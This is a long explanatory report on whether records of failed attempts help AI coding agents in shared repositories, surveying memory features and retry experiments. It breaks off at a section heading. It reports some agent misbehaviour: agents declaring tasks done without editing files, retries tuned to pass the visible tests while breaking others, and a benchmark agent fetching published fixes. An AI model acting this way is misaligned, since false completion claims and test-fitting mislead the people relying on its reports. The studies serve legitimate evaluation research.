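# Records of failed attempts for AI coding agents in shared codebases

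## What agents forget between sessions, and what could be kept

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result until it finishes or gives up. One run of an agent is a session. A new session begins with no memory of earlier ones, except for saved text that a person or program loads into it. When many people and agents work on the same code, an agent can spend time on an approach that another agent already tried and a reviewer rejected. A record of the failed attempt, kept where later agents can find it, might prevent some of this repetition, but someone has to write it and it has to stay correct.

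UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of lecture slides for a programming course, gives a small example. On a Monday, a user tells an agent that students on Windows cannot run one of the course's build commands. To repair it, the agent writes a line that gets the path of the project's top folder from Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. That line is the bug, because one Windows version of Git prints paths beginning with `/c/`, and Python on Windows reads `/c/` as `C:\c\`, a folder that does not exist. The session takes forty minutes and includes one wrong repair and one revert. On Wednesday, the agent is asked in a new session in the same repository to add the build command to a new assignment, and it writes the same line again.

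The slides are teaching material, so the exchange they show may well have been tidied. But the bug was real, and the course's repository has an entry on it dated 12 August 2026.

### How a session works, and why the next one starts blank

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent may first run them to see the errors, then find the code responsible, change it and run the tests again. Each result is added to the model's input and shapes the next step. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and manages the model's input.

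A model's context is its entire input at a given moment: the user's requests, file contents, command output and any standing instructions. The model has no other working memory, so a fact found early in a session affects a later step only if the text is still in the context or the agent wrote it to a file. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* gives the example of a request, late in a session, to make a chart clearer. Fulfilling it may depend on earlier decisions about which data file holds the full totals and whether the figures for 2026 are partial.

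An agent forgets some things before the session ends. As the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can drop detailed instructions from the beginning. The rest is lost when the session ends, because the next one starts with a fresh context.

The session's log survives, at least for a while. Claude Code writes each message, command and result to a text file on the user's machine, called a transcript, which researchers often call a trajectory. A user can reopen an old session from this file, but a new session does not read it unprompted. According to Anthropic, the program deletes old transcripts after a set retention period. A complete account of Monday's mistake therefore probably existed on somebody's laptop on Tuesday, but nothing prompted Wednesday's agent to look for it.

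### What a shared codebase preserves

A repository holds a project's files and their history, which is recorded as commits, each a saved set of changes with a short message. People and agents usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of development that doesn't affect the main version. They then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Automated checks build and test the code, reviewers comment on it, and a maintainer either merges the pull request or closes it without merging. Several agents can work at once, each on its own branch. Claude Code has access to the files on its current branch, any uncommitted changes and the recent commit history.

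That history is good at showing what changed but much worse at showing why. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, gives the example of a message that says a fix now handles an expired login token but explains almost nothing about why the code was written that way. When an agent writes the message, it typically summarises the change, which a reader could learn from the change itself. *Lore* also argues that recorded knowledge is shrinking relative to the amount of code. That is plausible, but the paper infers it from how fast AI tools add code and does not measure it.

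Attempts that never reached the main version are harder to find. A maintainer may delete an abandoned branch. A closed pull request normally stays on the hosting site, but it isn't among the files an agent opens when it starts work, so the agent has to know to search for it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied about 33,600 pull requests from five coding agents, of which maintainers had merged 71%. They sampled 600 of the rejected ones to find out what went wrong. Thirty-eight had become inaccessible through deletion or archiving, and another 228 had closed without any meaningful human interaction.

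Even where the discussion survives, it often gives no reason for the rejection. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of cases, nobody had explained the rejection. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so the lack of explanation is mostly a long-standing habit of software projects and only slightly a reaction to machine-written code. Among the agents, it was about 83% for OpenAI's Codex but just under half for Claude Code and for Cognition's Devin.

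*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a much lower figure. It could not classify 33.1% of 353 rejected agent pull requests. Most of the gap probably exists because this study also counted failing checks and tests as evidence, while Nakashima and colleagues relied on what people had written. If so, a team can recover some reasons from machine output even when no reviewer wrote them down. Both Ehsani's and Nakashima's samples come from popular public projects in 2025, when the agents were weaker. A company that requires a written review for every change will probably have better records.

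### Three kinds of failure record

A failure record is a stored account of an attempt that failed or that somebody rejected, including the reason. The evidence for the record depends on how the attempt ended.

Many attempts end inside a session. The agent tries a library, finds it unsuitable and moves on, and nobody else sees the attempt. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that spent several days building a program to model the early universe. The agent kept a progress file, where it might typically note that one numerical solver could not handle the equations and that it had switched to another. The evidence for such an entry is the transcript of the commands the agent ran and their output. The conclusion is the agent's own and could be wrong, since an approach may fail because the agent carried it out badly.

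A rejected fix is a concrete change that failed a test or that a person turned down. The rejection may have little to do with whether the code worked. Among the 600 rejections that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 142 were duplicates of work in another pull request and 24 were features the maintainers did not want, while 99 failed the automated build or tests and 19 were judged incorrect by reviewers. Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found signs of technical failure in only 35.7% of its cases. A record that contains only the word "rejected" could therefore steer later agents away from a good solution.

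Third, a change can pass review and then cause problems in production. People then work out what happened from system logs, monitoring data and their own recollections, and they may write a postmortem. It is clear in these cases that something failed, which is not true of many rejected proposals. The explanation of why it failed is still a reconstruction, often made some time later.

### Transcripts, lessons and instruction files

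The same mistake can produce several kinds of text with different uses. Monday's transcript contains all forty minutes of the Texas session, including the wrong repair and the user's correction. A lesson is a short conclusion drawn from a transcript, usually by a model. Here, the lesson is that Git's answer is unusable for Python on Windows. Lessons are quick to read, but shortening a transcript can introduce errors. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, points out that a successful change may produce a memory that generalises too far, while a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. It also stresses that a stored record counts as learning only when a later run uses it and does better as a result.

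An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that holds the project's standing rules and that the harness loads at the start of a session. The Texas course put a prohibition there: "Never let `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` reach a Python interpreter." The reasoning went into a second file, HISTORY.md, which agents search only when they need to know why something is the way it is. The entry there records that the obvious alternative, climbing through the folders to the top one, produces the same bad path when the build tool does it. A relative path works. This entry is the failure record. An agent can follow the rule without it, but an agent or a student who wanted to tidy up the code would not know that the tidier version had already failed.

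The essay *Coding Agents Do Not Need Personal Memory* argues that a coding agent should use the repository as its memory, because people can review the files there and easily undo changes. It recommends keeping design decisions and their reasons in the repository, but leaving what an agent tried and what failed in the conversation, as temporary state. Mishra-Sharma takes the opposite view, writing that without notes on failed approaches "successive sessions will re-attempt the same dead ends." This is a practitioner's judgement from a long project, not a measurement. The two positions are partly compatible, because a task that fits into one session may need no memory beyond the conversation, whereas Anthropic's project to build a C compiler, which Mishra-Sharma also mentions, ran to roughly 2,000 sessions.

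### What the main products remember in late 2026

All the main coding agents can read standing instructions from files. Several of them also take notes automatically, and here the designs differ.

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md, along with notes that the agent writes for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory. These notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, ongoing work and decisions, and pointers to outside information, and they stay on one machine. The agent skips anything it could derive from the code. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, *How Claude remembers your project*, gives debugging fixes as an example of what to skip, whereas the June version listed debugging insights among the things worth saving. Under the current rules, the agent might still save a user's correction, but probably not a dead end it discovered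 by itself.

Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that turns earlier conversations into local files, which can include known pitfalls. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documentation. In August, OpenAI added an opt-in timeline of the user's activity across selected apps and websites, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

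The code editor Cursor relies on written rules stored in the repository, and Cursor's *Rules* suggests adding one when the agent keeps making the same mistake. GitHub's Copilot agent comes closest to a shared automatic memory, since it stores facts that other users of the same repository can use. Google's Antigravity is also designed to extract knowledge from conversations automatically, but in *Knowledge Items*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user live4golf reported that their list of knowledge items was empty after six weeks of work.

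None of these functions has a separate type of record for a failed attempt and the reason it failed. The notes that accumulate without effort are mostly stored on one person's computer. As UT Austin warns, an agent on one laptop can then follow a rule that an agent working from a fresh copy of the project has never seen.

### How often agents rediscover the same facts

The best available count of how often coding agents rediscover facts about a repository comes from Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for such agents. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) covers 107 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex worked on real tasks from the AI SDK, an open-source project from the company Vercel. Dosu extracted 242 facts about the repository from the session logs. Of these, 100 appeared in a single session, and 74 came up in several sessions on the same task, which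 is unsurprising because both agents attempted the same tasks. The remaining 68 (28%) recurred across different tasks.

The most common fact agents worked out was that they had to build the project's other packages before they could run a package's tests. This happened in 59 sessions, covering 40 tasks. In one, Codex was making a small addition, and its tests failed because the program could not import a package. The package was there, but its compiled output was missing.

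Some of this repetition was inevitable because no session had access to what the others had found, so agents had to rediscover anything their tasks had in common. The count measures how much knowledge the tasks shared, not how much time the agents lost or how much of it a memory would have saved. Dolezal also notes that the 59 sessions were not 59 identical failures. The facts concern how the project works, so they do not show how often agents repeat a fix that a reviewer has already rejected.

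A line in an instruction file may not be enough to prevent such failures. The repository's AGENTS.md already listed the build step, and Codex had loaded that file in every run, but the agent did not connect a puzzling error message to the step it had skipped. A record of an earlier failure could supply that connection, while a script that always builds before testing could make it unnecessary. Dosu's own stored pages linked failures to fixes, but they also contained wrong file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support.

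For a team that runs agents on shared code, the practical question is whether a record of Monday's failure would have helped the agent in Wednesday's session do better than an agent that simply retries after each failure. The improvement would also have to be large enough to justify the work of writing the record and keeping it trustworthy.

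## Does a record of the failure help when the same task is tried again?

The simplest way to test a failure record is to give it to an agent retrying the same task, since the record might be irrelevant to a different one. Its effect is still hard to measure because many second attempts succeed without any record.

### Why a plain retry is the baseline

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task soon diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether a change resolves the issue. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero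 did not make the results repeatable.

Suppose a team gives a coding agent a written lesson after every failure, and the share of tasks it solves rises from 34% to 50% over a few attempts. The extra attempts alone might have produced the same rise. To find out whether the lessons helped, the team has to compare this result with that of plain retries, in which the agent starts again from the same point with no information about earlier attempts.

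### Reflexion and its programming results

The practice of having a model write a reflection between attempts comes largely from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, a model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The model does not change. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 scored 91% with this method, against 80% for a single answer without it. On MBPP, a similar set, it scored slightly lower with reflection (77% against 80%). The agent decided when to stop by running tests it had written itself, and about 16% of the programs that passed those tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

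The HumanEval comparison allowed the method several tries but the baseline only one, so some of the 11 points could come from trying again. Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of tests and reflections separately on 50 hard Rust problems. The model solved 60% without either, and also 60% when it could test and revise its code but wrote no reflections. With both, it solved 68%, or four more problems. Reflections without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and kept editing it. A much weaker model gained nothing from the full method on HumanEval.

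The evidence was stronger in a text-based household game, where the baseline agent could also start over. The baseline agent stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the Reflexion agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. But in *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion runs on this game with GPT-3.5 and found 16 tasks on which the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks named the object the task was about. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, for example, the agent wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each trial, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its notes, it had needed seven trials for one and eight for the other. The other 14 tasks remained unsolved after ten trials, so most of the 16 were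 probably too hard for the model.

### Five ways to retry 181 failures

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far on real repositories in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* They took 75 known bugs from 12 open-source Python projects and gave each one six times to an agent that used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent saw the public bug report and the output of the failing tests. It could respond at most eight times, and each response had to be a command, a test run or a declaration that it was done. Of 449 usable attempts, 268 passed the tests that reveal the bug and 181 failed. They then retried each failed attempt five times, always starting from the original code.

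| What the retry received | Retries that passed | Difference from plain retry in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | |
| The transcript of the failed attempt, with long messages shortened | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) |
| A lesson the same model wrote from that transcript | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| An automatic digest of failing tests, error lines and changed files | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) |
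| The lesson and the digest together | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) |

All four kinds of memory did better than the plain retry, but none of the differences was statistically significant after Ye and colleagues corrected for making four comparisons. The results are compatible with no gain or with a gain of almost 20 points, though they make serious harm unlikely.

The intervals are wide mainly because the failures differed so much. In 63 of the 181 cases none of the five retries succeeded, and in 17 all of them did. One of those 17 was a bug in the web framework Tornado. In the first attempt, the agent declared the task done before changing any files. Every retry fixed the bug, including the one given no information about the failure.

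The lesson did no better than the transcript the model wrote it from. Its pass rate was 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 8.7 points lower to 4.9 points higher. A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents. The lesson added 0.9 cents and more than 20 seconds of waiting, while the transcript added 0.4 cents. The lessons were not obviously bad, since 93% of them named a file that the real fix changes. But when the failed attempt had edited any files, it had edited a correct one about as often (95%) as the lesson named one (96%). The lesson also listed more files, so it was a less precise guide.

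Ye and colleagues then repeated three of the conditions with the larger gpt-5.4. This model succeeded on 365 of 450 first attempts, leaving only 85 failures to retry. A plain retry fixed 43.5% of them. The transcript added 10.6 percentage points and the lesson 7.1, but both intervals extended almost 20 points in either direction. The estimates resemble those for the smaller model but are too imprecise to confirm them.

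### Why the retries with memory passed more often

The plain retries often failed because the agent never edited a source file, which happened in 56 of 181 cases. In 22 of these it declared the task done anyway, and in the others it ran out of responses or output. When the agent had the transcript, 25 retries ended without an edit, and it declared the task done in four of them.

Memory made little difference once the agent edited source code. In every condition, at least 94% of the retries that changed source code changed a file that the real fix also changes. Among the retries that edited such a file, 44% passed without memory and 46% with the transcript. Nearly all of the apparent gain from the transcript could therefore come from agents making edits more often when they had it. Ye and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they do not treat it as proof of a cause.

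The limit of eight responses may also have exaggerated the effect, because an agent allowed more responses might give up less often. In the repeat with gpt-5.4, the transcript again raised the share of retries with an edit, by a significant 14.1 points. The lesson raised it by 5.9 points, which was not significant. The researchers had predicted that both would help, so their formal hypothesis failed.

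Every kind of memory in the experiment began with a notice that an earlier attempt had failed and that the code was back in its original state. That notice alone might have been enough to stop an agent from declaring an untouched task finished, so Ye and colleagues ran another round in which some retries received only the notice.

The notice had no significant effect on either model. With gpt-5.4-mini, 28% of plain retries passed, compared with 31% of retries with the notice and 43% of retries with the transcript. With gpt-5.4, the figures were 48%, 41% and 58%. The transcript's 12.2-point lead over the notice with the smaller model was the only significant result among the 12 comparisons in this round, and it comes from a run that stopped early, after 156 of the 181 failures. I still expect the transcript's content to matter, though it is unclear how much, because both models passed more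 often with the transcript than with the notice, and the notice had so little effect.

### Two results that looked better than they were

Technical faults interrupted the main experiment, and 46 of the 75 planned tasks finished before the rest. On those 46, the transcript raised the pass rate by 18.6 points, which was significant after correction (p = 0.007). The researchers saw this result before completing the other 29 tasks. On those 29, the pass rate was 5.9 points lower with the transcript than with plain retries, which reduced the overall gain to the 9.4 points in the table.

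The team ran the tasks in roughly alphabetical order by project, so the later ones came from different codebases. Plain retries fixed 46% of the failures in the last batch, compared with 17% and 28% in the two earlier ones. If the team had stopped at 46 tasks, it would have reported a large and apparently reliable benefit.

The second problem is that a change can count as a success because it passes the tests that reveal the bug, yet still break something else. Ye and colleagues ran every successful retry against the project's full test suite and looked for tests that pass with the real fix but failed with the agent's. They found such failures in 3 of 54 successful plain retries and 3 of 67 with the lesson. The failures were more common with the transcript (11 of 71), the digest (9 of 64) and the combination of lesson and digest (16 of 72).

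If a retry must also avoid these failures to count as a success, the transcript's gain shrinks from 9.4 to 5.0 points and the combination's from 9.9 to 2.8. The lesson's gain stays at 7.2 and is now the largest. One possible reason is that an agent that reads exactly how the last change failed the visible tests writes its next change to satisfy those tests. The counts are small, though, and some of the failures are minor. For example, the formatting tool Black has tests that check whether its own source code is formatted correctly. Excluding tests of this kind and some that measure timing leaves the lesson and the transcript almost level, at 6.7 and 6.1 points.

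This is a reason for teams to run the whole test suite after a retry, particularly if the agent has seen the earlier test output. It also leaves open the choice between transcripts and lessons.

### How large a reliable test would have to be

Ye and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 106 to 210 tasks on which the agent fails at least once to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 7 points. With a stricter threshold that allows for several comparisons, the range rises to 150 to 299. For a gain of 10 points, the ranges are 52 to 103 and, with the stricter threshold, 74 to 146. Their own study had 52 such tasks among its 75, so a study of a 7-point gain would need two to six times as many.

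Retrying the same tasks more times would help much less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models on coding problems and found that about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty by only about 14%. Repetition is more useful when the set of tasks is fixed and large. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

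### Two smaller studies

The other direct tests are very small by comparison. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, in which agents write programs for data analyses taken from published research. After a failure, a separate agent wrote a short structured record for the next attempt. The pass rate was 31.6% on the first attempt, 31.6% with a plain retry and 36.8% with one record. It was 44.7% after three rounds of ordinary self-debugging, in which the agent sees its previous code and the output, and 47.4% with a record distilled from three failed rounds.

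With 38 tasks, the increase from 31.6% to 36.8% is two tasks, and the increase from 44.7% to 47.4% is one. The agent also got a fourth attempt along with the distilled record, and the whole procedure used about 101,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 56,000 for self-debugging. Wang reports no plain retries with three or four attempts, so the 44.7% and 47.4% figures have no matching baseline.

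One case does show how a record could help. The task was to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and the agent tried three versions of a neural network, all of which ran out of time. The record listed these as a single failed approach and recommended simple linear regression, which passed. With self-debugging, the agent had kept adjusting the network.

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a reminder within a single session. The agent used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google. Whenever the harness cut older text to save space, it put the latest finding about the code back into the agent's input. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without. On 50 more tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without. In total, it solved 47 of the 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without.

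When Renor ran the first 48 tasks twice without any reminder, 19% had a different outcome the second time, so swings of this size are to be expected. The combined result makes a gain of more than about 6 points unlikely for this model. The experiment does not show what a record would do after a failure, because the agent was still on its first attempt. The agent could also write notes for itself but did so in only 6 of 48 runs, which is a practical obstacle.

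### Which agents benefit

For very small models, information about the failure can make the next attempt worse. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, gave all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to an agent with a 4-billion-parameter model. After a failure, plain retries succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for retries that included the failed change and the test output. The researchers then trained the model on sequences that required it to recover from its own failures. After this training, retries with the information succeeded 19.0% of the time, compared with 17.0% for plain retries.

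The failed code seems to be the harmful part. The trained model recovered in 15.7% of cases when given only its previous change, compared with 20.4% when given only the test output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in small agents that repeat a command that has just failed, where the text of the command caused the repetition, not the error message. Stripping failed code from every record would be premature, however, because the agents that Ye and colleagues tested passed the target tests slightly more often with the full transcript than with the digest, which left the old code out.

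Yang (2026) makes a broader claim in *Why Retrying Fails*, that a failed attempt left in the context generally raises the error rate of the next one. The evidence is that agents solved 81.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks within three attempts, while independent attempts with equal chances of success would have solved 98.6%. But differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same kind of gap. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt solved 52.9% within five, although the attempts shared no context. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, five attempts would have solved about 88%.

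Even when feedback helps, the reason may have little to do with the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. Ready-made advice, selected by the type of failure, raised recovery within five retries from 68.3% to 85.3%. Advice taken from other failures on the same task worked just as well (86.1%), and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. The advice was general, such as gripping an object at its centre, and the model could have used it from the start. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the same advice reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. With a 32-billion-parameter model on a stacking task, plain retries fixed 52 of 55 failures and the advice brought no improvement.

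A good diagnosis of the specific failure may help more. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out the cause of a failure from detailed logs and passes on advice only if the evidence supports it and the agent can act on it. The next attempt succeeded in 21.8% of 257 failed cases, 12.5 percentage points more than with the best alternative they tried. The diagnosis was right in 65% of cases, so the next attempt often failed even when the system had correctly identified the cause.

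An agent that misunderstands its failure may gain nothing from remembering it. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents that solve visual puzzles on a screen, none of 126 retries completed the level with any form of memory, and 79% ended in the same dead end. In their summaries, the agents blamed things like a click that had not registered. None identified the real problem, which was that the agent had used up the free spaces it needed.

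These results give little reason to hand failure records to a very small model that has not been trained to use them. For models in the range of gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4, a modest benefit is more likely than not, and much of it may come from getting the agent to attempt a change at all. A stronger agent that rarely gives up and often succeeds on a plain retry has less to gain, although its remaining failures are also the hardest. None of these experiments tested the best agents of late 2026 with a normal working budget. Passing on the transcript is still easy enough to try, provided that the team compares it with plain retries on its own tasks and runs the full test suite on the results.

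## Does a repository's past help with new tasks?

Most agents that could use a failure record in a shared codebase will be working on a different task from the one that failed. Wednesday's agent in the Texas course had little reason to look for notes on Windows paths. Monday's record can help only if someone kept it, the agent or a search program finds it, its advice fits the new code, and the agent applies that advice properly. If the agent finds a record that does not fit, it may do worse than with no record.

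Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 use real repositories to test whether a project's past helps with new tasks. Both suggest that the past contains something useful, but they give different impressions of how much of it agents get through today's memory systems, which take notes on earlier sessions and search those notes in later ones.

### What a well-chosen lesson is worth

*VibeMemBench* (2026) has 111 coding tasks from 90 public repositories. Fewer than a third are bug fixes, and the rest include new features, interface changes and configuration work. For each task, the researchers looked for earlier tasks in the same repository that had a similar fix. An agent worked on each earlier task, and a model condensed its transcript and final change into a lesson that gave the type of bug, its cause, the pattern of the fix and a general conclusion.

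The researchers chose tasks in a way that strongly favours memory. They used the real fix for each new task to find similar earlier tasks, although neither the agent nor the model that wrote the lesson saw that fix. The model that wrote the lesson saw the new task's description, which a system taking notes in advance cannot do. The researchers also included a task only if a lesson raised the score of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the best lesson for each task, this model's resolution rate rose from 43.2% to 78.6%. Some of that rise is luck, because the researchers picked the best lesson after only four runs with each candidate.

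The more informative test gave the same lessons to five other models, with four runs per task.

| Model | No memory | Selected lesson | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) | 63.7% |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) | not tested |
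| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) | not tested |

Four of the five models did better with the lesson, but the interval for every model's gain includes zero. The five results also aren't independent, because they share the same tasks and lessons. The lessons still most likely produce a small gain on average. The researchers already knew that these tasks had a useful precedent, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

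The irrelevant text was a fixed passage of everyday sentences about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat, which the researchers inserted in the same place as the lesson. All three models that received it did slightly worse, which suggests that extra text alone does not explain the gains. The researchers did not match its length to that of the lessons, so the control is imperfect.

All five models took fewer steps with a lesson, but the results with the dumpling passage also cast doubt on whether the lessons reduced effort. GLM-5 saved the most steps with a lesson, 10.9 out of an average of 77.1, but it also saved 7.8 with the dumpling passage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved slightly more with the dumpling passage than with the lesson.

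According to *VibeMemBench*, a lesson's value depends mainly on whether the model needs it. Lessons helped on tasks that a model did not always solve without memory and hurt on tasks it had solved in all four runs. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because a model that succeeded four times with some luck will tend to do a little worse on the next four runs, whatever text it receives. On the tasks they had always solved, the three models lost 26, 14 and 11 successful runs with the lessons and 22, 13 and 9 with the irrelevant text, so the content of the lessons caused little of the loss. On the other tasks, the models gained 26, 25 and 31 successful runs with the lessons but only 7, 10 and 6 with the irrelevant text. This comparison is stronger evidence than the overall scores that the lessons helped.

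### What the memory systems retrieved

In ordinary use, nobody picks the right lesson for an agent, so the researchers had four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) select one record per task from the repository's history. They tested each system with three models. Eleven of the twelve pairings did no better than the same model without memory. The changes ranged from −5.5 to +2.0 percentage points and averaged −2.4.

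Only one of the twelve intervals, for Mem0 with GLM-5 (−10.6 to −0.5), excludes zero, so the evidence that the systems failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Renor, whose reminders within a session also made no measurable difference, sees the same pattern in both results. Retrieving more records did not solve the problem, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below its no-memory result with any number of Mem0 records from one to five.

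The researchers classified 231 cases in which a model did worse with a system's record than without it. In 69% of them, the system had found relevant history, but the record left out the fix or buried it in raw transcript. In 16%, the relevant history had never entered the system's store, and in 1% the system had retrieved something unrelated. In 13%, the record was adequate and the agent failed anyway. The categories are imprecise, since two other models that judged the same cases agreed with the labels only 56% and 44% of the time. Both models still attributed most of the failures to the record.

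Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved one task from aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, in all four runs. When A-MEM supplied 334 lines from the report on another issue, including its instructions, the agent turned to the part of the code discussed there and failed all four runs. With a one-line record from Mem0, it solved the task every time. The selected lesson for this task was five lines long.

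### Histories as projects accumulate them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *MemDev-Bench* on 344 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 2,987 earlier pull requests from the same 12 Python projects. They did not pick issues on which they knew memory would help. They found the earlier pull requests by following references between pull requests and tracing the history of the files involved. Each had to predate the pull request that resolved the issue, and reviewers removed anything that gave away the solution. A model labelled each earlier pull request as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the new task, and three engineers checked the labels. About 40% of the pull requests were related.

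The researchers turned the earlier pull requests into tasks with tests. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through them in date order while a memory system saved notes. The agent then attempted the new task three times with those notes.

Chen and colleagues had to stop the agent from looking up the answers. Without memory, it solved 93% of the tasks when it had free access to the web, often by retrieving the published fix, and 73% when those sources were blocked. The rules also barred it from reading the project's commit history, so the agent without memory had less information about the project's past than an ordinary coding agent would.

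In three preliminary runs without memory, the agent failed at least twice on 133 tasks and succeeded at least twice on 211. The researchers kept all 133 and a sample of 50 from the 211. In three fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of the 133 and 94.0% of the 50. Using these fresh runs as the baseline avoids much of the artefact that affects *VibeMemBench*.

Each task is run three times with memory and three times without. Each run with memory is compared to each run without it, which gives nine pairs per task. The effect of memory is reported as rescue, the share of pairs in which the agent succeeds only with memory, and harm, the share in which it succeeds only without it. If an agent solves a task once without memory and twice with it, four pairs count as rescue and one as harm. The difference, three pairs out of nine, equals the change in the resolution rate.

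Two sets of runs without memory would also show some rescue and harm, because the outcomes vary by chance. A harm rate of 7% therefore does not mean that memory spoiled 7% of the runs. Only the difference between the two rates shows whether memory helped overall. These are the averages for the five memory systems in the main experiment:

| Earlier tasks in the history | Usually failed tasks: rescue / harm | Usually solved tasks: rescue / harm |
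|---|---|---|
| 3–10, all related | 11.7% / 7.1% | 3.4% / 2.5% |
| 7–21, related and unrelated | 11.5% / 8.0% | 3.2% / 3.7% |
| 13–35, a longer repository history | 11.7% / 7.0% | 2.6% / 3.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm but barely changes rescue. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but the third does not fit it well, because harm falls again in the longest histories. The differences are about a percentage point, so the effect may be small or absent for systems that select what the agent sees.

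The drop in performance from unrelated history looks larger when the agent receives every earlier transcript in full. The agent solved about 97% of the usually solved tasks when it received only related transcripts, 92.7% when it also received unrelated ones, and 90.0% with the longer history. On the usually failed tasks, it solved 39.6% with full transcripts from the longer history, almost the same as the 40.0% average for the memory systems.

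With full transcripts, the agent took about 34% fewer steps and wrote 28% less output than it did without memory, whereas the five memory systems left the number of steps almost unchanged. It searched and read files less often, and about half of the reduction came between its first and last edits. However, on the usually solved tasks, the longer history raised the average input from 3.1 million to 23.0 million tokens per run. The success rate in those runs also fell to 90.0%, so the shorter sessions were not reliably better.

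Memory seems to have helped mainly after the agent had found the right files. The agent without memory failed 68 tasks in all three fresh runs, but it still changed 74% of the files that the real fixes change, and memory rarely raised that figure. With memory, the edits inside those files came closer to the real fix in most conditions, and more of the tests for the missing behaviour passed. Some of this improvement would have occurred without memory, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed three times in a row.

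A quicker trial of 29 other memory systems gave resolution rates from 46.0% to 52.7%, compared with 47.8% without memory. Each system was run only once on 150 tasks, most of which agents usually fail, so the ranking means little. A plain text search over a small database reached 50.0%.

### When the rescues outweigh the harm

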